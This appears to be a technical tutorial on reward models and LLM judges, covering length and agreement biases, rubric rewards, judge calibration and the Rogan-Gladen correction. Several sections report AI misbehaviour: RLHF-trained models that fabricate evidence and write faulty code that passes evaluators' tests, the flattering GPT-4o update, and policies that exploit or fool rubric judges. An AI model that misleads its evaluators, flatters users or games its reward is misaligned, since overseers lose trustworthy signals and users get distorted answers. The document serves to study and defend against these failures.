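Annotators can also approve a wrong answer simply because they miss the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such mistakes harder to spot. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers ran three experiments, each with a different reward:

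- For questions, a reward model learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of task.
- Also for questions, a more general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' responses.
- For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

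Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to questions and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. After RLHF, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points and the share of programs by 14, but the models were hardly more accurate. Where the models were wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward and from 47% to 70% with the second. For programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

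These results may not hold once bugs in the code are fixed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs could explain much of the evidence, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. According to a comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the critique, Wen defended the setup as realistic.

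The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary RLHF. The evaluators also had an unusually hard task, because a typical passage was about 5,000 tokens long, which takes around 15 minutes to read. But many annotation jobs also leave little time for checking, and a reward learned from hurried judgements can't penalise mistakes the annotators missed.

### The GPT-4o update

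In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to a combination of changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

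The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is possible even if all of them slightly encourage flattery. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.5 units higher than a flattering one, and three changes each add 0.2 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.1 higher with any two of the changes, but 0.1 lower with all three.

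The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery.
- **A trial with a small group of users** suggested that they liked the new model. Such trials measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so they shared a weakness with the new reward.
- **Expert testers** said the model felt "slightly off", though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive.

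OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for flattery and let behaviour problems block a release.

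OpenAI published no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed, and called its explanation an early assessment. The case still shows why a team shouldn't judge a new reward only by whether users like the result. Thumbs ratings come from the same people who wrote the prompts, so they can reward agreement in the way Shapira and colleagues describe.

### Correcting the reward for length and agreement

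If developers know that annotators credit 0.4 units per 100 words, they can subtract that amount from the learned reward. In the opening example, this puts the longer response 0.5 units behind again. The figure is hard to estimate because longer responses are sometimes better, and a correction that ignores this penalizes useful detail.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty can also cause damage elsewhere. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 reward units per 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times.

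| Result after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. The researchers suspect that the penalty made the model express doubt less often, since doing so takes extra words and reward models already score it lower. Without a penalty, training left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged.

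The way developers measure length bias can also mislead them. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across a set of prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models then favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. The correlation within each prompt is the one that matters, because training compares responses to the same prompt.

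Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the reward model. They compared its internal activity on padded and concise correct answers, then removed the difference before the model calculated its reward. This cut the average correlation between reward and length for a given prompt from 0.10 to 0.04, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method didn't work for flattery, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right.

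Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. In the example where agreeing earns an extra 0.3 units, a penalty of 0.3 keeps agreement at its original 20%. They proved that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model this way. The method needs a reliable detector of false beliefs and agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty doesn't remove any flattery the model started with.

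Developers should measure the length, stated confidence, flattery and accuracy of the trained policy's responses, whatever correction they use. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases, and none reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

### Early stopping, several reward models and fresh labels

Early stopping works against overoptimisation if developers can tell when true quality peaks. The learned reward keeps rising after that peak, so they need to evaluate copies of the policy saved during training, using human judges or another independent test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn this could depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests letting the policy move further when there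 are more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

Stopping training early limits the damage from annotators' biases, but even a little training may do some harm. In the padding example, quality falls from the first extra word. On a prompt where the reward favours agreement on average, even light training makes the model more agreeable.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three models give one response rewards of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.3, and another response 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The first has the higher average, but the second ranks higher if each response is judged by its lowest reward. Using the lowest reward prevents one model's mistaken high score from deciding the result. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models reduced the exploitation of their errors without eliminating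 it. If every model learned from annotators who like long responses, they will all score padding highly, and comparing their scores won't reveal the bias.

Collecting new labels lets annotators judge the kinds of response that training has made common. Annotators who like 200 extra words may dislike 1,000, and their new labels would then correct a reward model that had extrapolated their preference for length too far. But they would still prefer the worse response 57% of the time if asked about the original pair again. To correct that bias, the developer has to change how annotators make the comparison, for example by instructing them to ignore padding or by showing them responses of similar length.

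### Helping annotators find faults

Some biases persist because answers are hard to check. Annotators may approve a convincing wrong answer even when their guidelines put accuracy first. Search engines, code tests and models that point out possible mistakes can help them check. In the relabelling tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, corrections improved the reward model most when annotators had tools like these.

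Giving annotators a tool isn't enough if they use it only for easy checks. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run programs, but tended to try a few simple inputs. A better tool would suggest harder inputs. It should also work differently from the policy, because a model similar to the policy may overlook the same mistakes.

Automatic detectors also need testing on realistic errors. Wen and colleagues tried one that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The detector had almost perfectly identified flaws that researchers deliberately trained another model to produce, but it did no better than chance on the errors that appeared after RLHF. The bugs in their training may have affected this result too.

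To test a tool that helps annotators find faults, a developer can have them judge 200 responses from the current policy, half of them with known faults, with and without the tool. Suppose annotators working alone find 35 of the 100 faulty responses and wrongly reject 10 of the 100 sound ones. With the tool, they find 70 but wrongly reject 30. The tool doubles the number of faulty responses they find, but their overall accuracy rises only from 62.5% to 70%. Counting wrong rejections matters because too many of them introduce a new bias against whatever the tool tends to flag.

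## Building an LLM judge from grading criteria and human verdicts

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that specifies what to grade and a rule for turning its output into a score. The table lists four ways to build one, ordered from least to most human data required.

| Kind of judge | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Prompted | Written instructions, and some verdicts to check the judge against |
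| Prompted, then revised | Several hundred verdicts, some for improving the prompt and the rest for testing it |
| Guided by expert rubrics | Criteria and weights for each prompt, and verdicts for testing |
| Fine-tuned | Often thousands of verdicts |

A developer can start with written instructions and buy more human data only if the judge disagrees with people too often.

### Writing the instructions

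*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a common design, in which the prompt gives the judge a conversation and one criterion and asks for an explanation followed by a verdict of true or false. To keep verdicts consistent, the prompt also specifies that a response must meet every part of a criterion to pass, but doesn't need to include every example the criterion lists after "such as".

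Zhang and colleagues changed one feature of this design at a time and checked the verdicts against a majority vote of three stronger models. Grading all of a response's criteria in a single call saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more lenient, mainly on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the best accuracy in five of the eight settings. They suspect that when a weak judge explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead to a mistaken verdict.

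Good instructions can't make up for a judge that is too weak. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges couldn't tell expert human writing from a model's in any of three kinds of writing.

### Revising the prompt against human verdicts

To improve a judge's prompt, a developer has people grade responses like those the judge will rate, runs the judge on the same responses, and reads the cases where the two sets of grades differ. Tabulating the judge's ratings against the human ones also helps, because the table makes clear some faults that an average would hide.

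*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in two LLM judges. Three people had rated each reply from a shopping chatbot for toxicity, from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning not toxic at all. Given a short rubric, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings, which is worse than chance. It was partly using the scale backwards, and reversing its ratings raised alpha to 0.39. Qwen 3.5 9B gave nearly every reply a 1 or a 2.

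Both judges improved greatly when the prompt included the longer guidelines the annotators had used. Alpha rose to 0.64 for Llama and from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen. A developer should therefore try the annotators' own guidelines before inventing new wording. But for bias and personalisation, the other two qualities people had rated, the longer guidelines helped some judges and hurt others.

A developer who tries many wordings of the judge's prompt needs a separate set of human verdicts for the final test. Suppose each of 20 prompts is correct 80% of the time. On 100 verdicts, each prompt's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points. If the prompts made unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 would appear to be correct about 87% of the time by luck. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, which makes this effect smaller, but testing the chosen prompt on fresh verdicts removes it.

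### Writing and weighting a rubric

A rubric written for each prompt can list what an expert would look for in a particular answer, which general instructions can't do. In *iRULER* (2026), a judge's essay scores agreed better with those of two experienced writing tutors when the judge had a rubric (0.88, against 0.76 without one, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to write a rubric. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, and each question tests a single requirement. The writers see the prompt but no responses, so they can't tailor the criteria to an answer they like. They include needs the user didn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators write separate versions, and a senior reviewer merges them, keeping only the criteria both annotators agree on and removing overlaps. The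 team then tries the rubric on new responses to check that it separates good ones from bad.

Weights record which criteria matter most. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sorted criteria into categories and gave essential ones a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common pitfall counted for 0.9. Other rubrics use points, with negative points for faults. The usual score is then

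score = points for all the criteria the response meets / total of the positive points

The table applies this to the Moon landing prompt, with a criterion for factual errors added to the earlier rubric. Response A is simple but wrongly says that three people walked on the Moon. Response B is accurate, but it is long and uses difficult words.

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that people walked on the Moon | 5 | Met | Met |
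| Uses words a six-year-old knows | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Has at most five sentences | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Gets a fact about the landing wrong | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Total | 11 possible | 5 | 5 |
| Score | | 45% | 45% |

The two responses tie, so anyone who thinks accuracy matters more than simple wording has to change the weights. With a penalty of 8 points for a wrong fact, A falls to 27% and B stays at 45%. The rubric's writers can check the weights with little effort by scoring a few pairs like this one, where they already know which response they want to win.

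A single grading error can matter more than any of these choices. If the judge overlooks the false claim, A scores 100%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 53,447 mistakes in which a judge marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all marked it as unmet. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the response only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or just a mention of the right topic. Strong and weak judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can prevent many of them by splitting compound criteria and stating the exact claim a response must contain.

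Writing rubrics takes a lot of expert labour. 科技迷M describes some contractors writing rubrics, others grading the rubrics, and others using them to grade responses. Developers would like models to write the rubrics, but model-written rubrics can miss important criteria. RubricBench tests judges on 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen partly because the worse response often looks better. Judges without a rubric picked the better response 40 to 50% of the time. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and those given human-written rubrics scored another 27 points higher. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to infer unstated ones.

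### Checking a judge against physicians

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example of large-scale expert rubrics. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians and worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two of these criteria. One gives a response 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The questions in their study had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

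OpenAI also had physicians check whether responses met 34 widely shared criteria, to compare their verdicts with a judge's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", which makes plain accuracy misleading. A judge that marked every criterion as met would be right about 77% of the time.

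HealthBench therefore uses macro-F1. For each of the two possible verdicts, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives the formula

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the verdict "met", TP is the number of criteria the judge correctly marks as met, FP the number it wrongly marks as met, and FN the number of met criteria it misses. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The judge that marks everything as met gets an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

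GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that grades HealthBench, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. On this evidence, the judge agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, gives a less favourable result. On 52 of the original cases, its English-language judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. The sample is small, but it shows that the result depends on the cases and the judge.

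Even when a judge is as good as a physician, its score for any single response is very uncertain. When two physicians applied the same criteria to the same response in *JHealthBench-L*, their final scores differed by 0.235 on average, almost a quarter of full marks. A judge that agrees with physicians as closely as they agree with each other may also make different kinds of mistakes than they do. Its mistakes may come from a steady bias, such as leniency, that averaging over many responses doesn't remove.

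Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but differences in their overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, and physicians split most often on borderline responses. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. A developer can therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing details, though such gaps and ambiguities explain only about 3% of it.

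*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning* has a design worth copying. Three senior physicians and an automated judge separately graded the same 159 responses. The researchers then scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. This gives the judge a human score to match instead of an arbitrary pass mark.

### Using rubrics as rewards

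A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested the resulting models on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each response from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
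| Judge sees a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

In the last three rows, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. In the researchers' other experiments, this worked better than adding up fixed weights, though a weighted sum is easier to inspect. Using one list of generic criteria for all prompts worked poorly.

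The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' only when the model had a reference answer. This may explain why results on model-written rubrics conflict. In *RubricBench*, the models saw only the prompt. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, also reports that model-written rubrics were worse than expert ones in comparisons where the model had no reference solution. An expert with time for only one task should probably write the answer and let a model draft the criteria from it.

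The scores in the table may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards in training and also graded the tests. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would look better than it was. Some of the improvement is real, since rubric training on science questions also raised scores on a multiple-choice test, which doesn't need a judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and found serious exploitation of GPT-4o-mini. They checked both judges against a panel of three leading models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited at each stage of training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench,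 the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked early and later lost a quarter of its improvement.

Even with a stronger judge, the trained policy covered more of the required points than the original model, but its responses were less accurate and less concise. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Every criterion in the training rubrics had a positive weight, so adding material could raise the policy's score, and false or irrelevant material didn't lower it. HealthBench's negative criteria partly address this, as long as the writers can foresee the faults.

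Other researchers have proposed ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in model-written rubrics before training. Where part of a task has a checkable answer, developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which the combination did better than either alone. Developers can test any of these remedies by planting known biases in a judge and observing how policies exploit them, as in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

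### Training a judge

A developer with enough verdicts can fine-tune the judge. The simplest method is to train it to imitate the verdicts by outputting the reference score for each prompt and response. The ordinary fine-tuning loss depends only on the probability the judge gives to the reference score. If that score is 7, two judges that give 7 the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the rest of its probability on 6 and the other puts it on 0.

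The judge can also learn to write out its reasoning before each score by imitating examples that contain both. These examples must come from a stronger model whose reasoning the developer can see, or from people who explain their verdicts at length.

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own reasoning and a score, and earns more when the score is closer to the reference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the reward

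r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / (u − l)²

where s is the reference score, ŝ is the judge's score, and l and u are the ends of the scale. An output with no valid score earns −1. On their scale of 0 to 9, the denominator is 81. If the reference is 7, a judge that answers 7 earns 1, one that answers 6 earns 0.99, one that answers 4 earns 0.89 and one that answers 0 earns 0.40.

These rewards are close together, but the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), magnifies the differences. Like REINFORCE leave-one-out, it compares each reward with an average, in this case the average reward for the judge's eight attempts at scoring the same response. It then divides the difference by the spread of the eight rewards, so even a small difference affects training.

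Liu and colleagues first trained their judges to imitate reasoning and then applied this reward. Most of the improvement from the second stage came from a drop in malformed answers, such as those in which the judge never stopped writing. Their share fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

### Biases a judge has or picks up

When a judge compares two responses, their order can decide the result. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges the same pairs in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. Judges were less consistent when the responses were similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge in their main test, was inconsistent on 7% of pairs written by models of very different ability and 25% of pairs written by a single model.

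The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of judge calls. Feng and colleagues also had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of responses, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. They suspect that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. When different people saw the two orders, their choices were also inconsistent, on 15% of the easier pairs and 33% of the harder ones.

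Judges can also favour responses from related models, so the judge that tests a policy should come from a different model family than both the policy and the judge that trained it. Liu and colleagues were training Qwen3 judges, so they did not get their reference scores from a Qwen3 model.

Fine-tuning can add the labellers' biases to those the judge already has. Of six fine-tuned judges that Feng and colleagues tested, five were more consistent than the models they came from, but JudgeLRM-3B was 10% less consistent. The researchers attribute this to biases in its training data. The larger JudgeLRM-7B improved, so they think small models may be more vulnerable to such biases.

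To check whether the judge learned a bias from its annotators, the developer needs pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, such as a concise answer and a padded version with the same content. More verdicts from the same annotators won't reveal the bias.

Judges can agree about the qualities of two responses and still disagree about which is better overall. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed on 86% of the separate qualities. On one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 overall, but all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found response A more insightful.

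The judges differed in how much weight they gave each quality. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Seven people who rated 21 disputed pairs showed a similar pattern, agreeing on 93% of the separate qualities but only 58% of the overall choices. Although average agreement on the separate qualities was high, the judges also perceived some qualities differently. When they disagreed overall, they agreed only 64% of the time on which response was more factually accurate.

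### When fine-tuning beats a better prompt

If a judge identifies the right qualities but weights them differently from people, a developer can correct the weights without retraining the judge. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers about the 87 qualities and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the reference preferences. They tested both this method and fine-tuning on four judges, and the table shows the average accuracy across the four.

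| Method | 256 labels per dataset | All training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 67.0% | 72.6% |

Without any adaptation, the average was 67.1%, so fine-tuning on 256 labels per dataset didn't help. With all the labels, roughly 2,200 per dataset on average, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges. An overall preference doesn't show which quality decided it, so learning that takes many examples. Reweighting leaves far less to learn, but grading 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls per pair. Using only the six most important qualities cuts that to 12. With the same six qualities, reweighting beat a rubric in the prompt on three judges and nearly matched it on the fourth.

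In the chatbot study, Janusko and colleagues had 9,615 human-rated replies, enough for training a judge to work better than rewording its prompt. They used soft prompt tuning, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the model unchanged and learns 32 vectors to put before the written prompt. The model processes these vectors like words. The trained judges agreed with people more than the same models did with the short rubric or the full guidelines. The trained Qwen 3.5 9B also beat two GPT models, accessed through OpenAI's service, on all three qualities. This comparison slightly favors the trained judge, because the GPT models had only the short rubric and the researchers chose the better of two training runs by its test results.

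Liu and colleagues trained their judges on far more data. A rubric raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement with the reference scores from 0.42 to 0.61, while fine-tuning on about 164,000 scores raised it to 0.88.

Fine-tuning is worth considering when a project has thousands of consistent verdicts and further changes to a good prompt no longer help. It can also make a small, cheap judge good enough to grade millions of responses. If there are only a few hundred verdicts, or the guidelines are still changing, the developer will usually do better to improve the prompt or adjust the weights of the grading criteria. With a fine-tuned judge, every change to the guidelines would mean relabelling and retraining.

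### A judge's test score and its value in training

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of responses, but that can't show how useful its scores will be for training a policy. In GRPO, a policy learns from differences between the scores of its responses to the same prompt. If a judge gives all the responses the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if every verdict is correct.

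This may be why Zhang and colleagues got better policies from 0–10 ratings than from true-or-false verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in every setting, but policies trained on them did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings also produced fewer ties. Most of the improvements were small, however, and the model that graded the policies came from the same family as the judge.

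Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, instead of human labellers to supply the reference scores. They trained several Qwen3 judges on these scores, measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples, and trained policies against each judge. They then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies.

| Judge | How it learned | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
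|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Imitated verdicts | 0.88 | Low by the end of training |
| Qwen3-14B with rubrics | Imitated verdicts | 0.90 | Low by the end of training |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning only | 0.86 | Low by the end of training |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitated reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 0.86 | High |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitated reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 0.89 | High |

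Nearly all the policies got close to full marks from the judge used to train them. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement, Qwen3-14B with rubrics, still produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored badly. A larger judge only delayed the decline. The fixed test contained only ordinary responses from existing models, not the unusual ones that training produces.

The high scores were misleading too. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from one of the best-scoring policies, they found it had learned to fool the judges instead of answering well. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b even after they rewrote its instructions to block it. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in Arena Hard, where this policy, built on the small Llama 3.1 8B, beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on creative writing. Imitating reasoning had made the judges more like gpt-oss-120b, and they shared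 its weaknesses.

The results are discouraging for training a judge on human scores alone. Annotators rarely write out their reasoning in detail, so such a judge would have to learn from verdicts or by reinforcement learning without reasoning to imitate. In this study, policies trained against either kind of judge did well only according to that judge. The study used no human labels, however, so results with them might differ.

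Policies trained with the Qwen3-8B judge that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict got higher scores from gpt-oss-120b than policies trained with versions that wrote about 200 or 40. But longer reasoning takes more computing, and running a reasoning judge during training can take at least as much as running the policy.

As with a reward model, the most direct test of a judge is to have people who can't see its scores grade the policy's responses at several stages of a short training run. The sample should include the responses the judge scored highest, because a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's errors will produce bad responses that score well.

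## Correcting a judge's scores with a human-labelled sample

Developers can use human grades to check whether a judge is good enough to use and to correct its scores. The correction requires a calibration set, a sample of typically a few hundred responses that both people and the judge have graded.

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A judge that passes or fails responses can make two kinds of mistake, so two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of good responses that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it fails. People decide which responses are good or bad, and the calculations treat their verdicts as correct.

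If a share θ of the responses is good, the judge's expected pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts good responses that pass, and the second counts bad ones that pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which gives a pass rate of 0.3 + 0.6θ.

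| Truly good responses | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

The judge overrates models whose answers are good less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones. It also shrinks the differences between models, so a real improvement of 10 points looks like 6.

Grading more responses doesn't correct the error in the measured pass rate. With 1,000 responses and a measured pass rate of 60%, the usual 95% margin of error is 3 points, so the interval runs from 57% to 63%. The true rate of 50% is well outside that interval, and a larger test would only narrow the interval around 60%.

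### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the example judge, a raw 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%, and a raw 66% becomes 60%.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades n test responses, and the calibration set has m₁ good and m₀ bad ones. Writing q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

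[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 1,000 test responses, 100 calibration responses of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the three terms in the numerator are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives 0.00275. The standard error is the square root of this, 5.2 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of test responses, the margin would still be about 9 points.

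Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to this formula to make it more reliable for small samples. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with these error rates, their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except where the raw rate was close to it.

### When human labels alone are better

A developer could instead use only the 200 human labels. If they come from a random sample of the test responses, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about 7 points. The corrected judge's margin is 10 points, so its estimate is less precise than the one from the human labels alone.

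This happens because the Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the most direct evidence in the sample, that people labelled 100 of the 200 responses good.

To find out how accurate the judge must be before the correction helps, suppose it grades an unlimited number of test responses, and its sensitivity and specificity are both q. With m human labels from a random sample, the corrected rate has a variance of q(1 − q) / [m(2q − 1)²], while human labels alone have a variance of θ(1 − θ) / m. The correction is more precise if

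q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² < θ(1 − θ)

The right-hand side is largest, at 1/4, when half the responses are good. In this most favourable case, the condition becomes (2q − 1)² > 1/2, so the judge must be right about 85% of the time (q > 0.854). If 90% of the responses are good, it must be right about 93% of the time.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes for and against Alpaca-13B, an early chat model. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it when estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

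Disagreement among voters may explain some of the trouble on Chatbot Arena. If people agree with one another on 73% of pairs, as InstructGPT's annotators did, a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would match individual votes at most 84% of the time, so no judge could reach 85%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The 85% condition applies to the Rogan-Gladen correction. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the judge's pass rate differs from people's on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the test set:

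corrected rate = judge's rate on test set − (judge's rate − people's rate on calibration set)

Suppose people label a random calibration set of 200 responses and rate 100 good and 100 bad. The example judge passes 90 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, or 60% overall. Its pass rate is therefore 10 points too high, so we subtract 10 points from its 60% on the test set to get 50%. The margin of error on this corrected rate is 6.8 points, only slightly smaller than the 6.9 points from the human labels alone.

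A tuned version starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the sample:

corrected rate = people's rate on calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on test set − judge's rate on calibration set)

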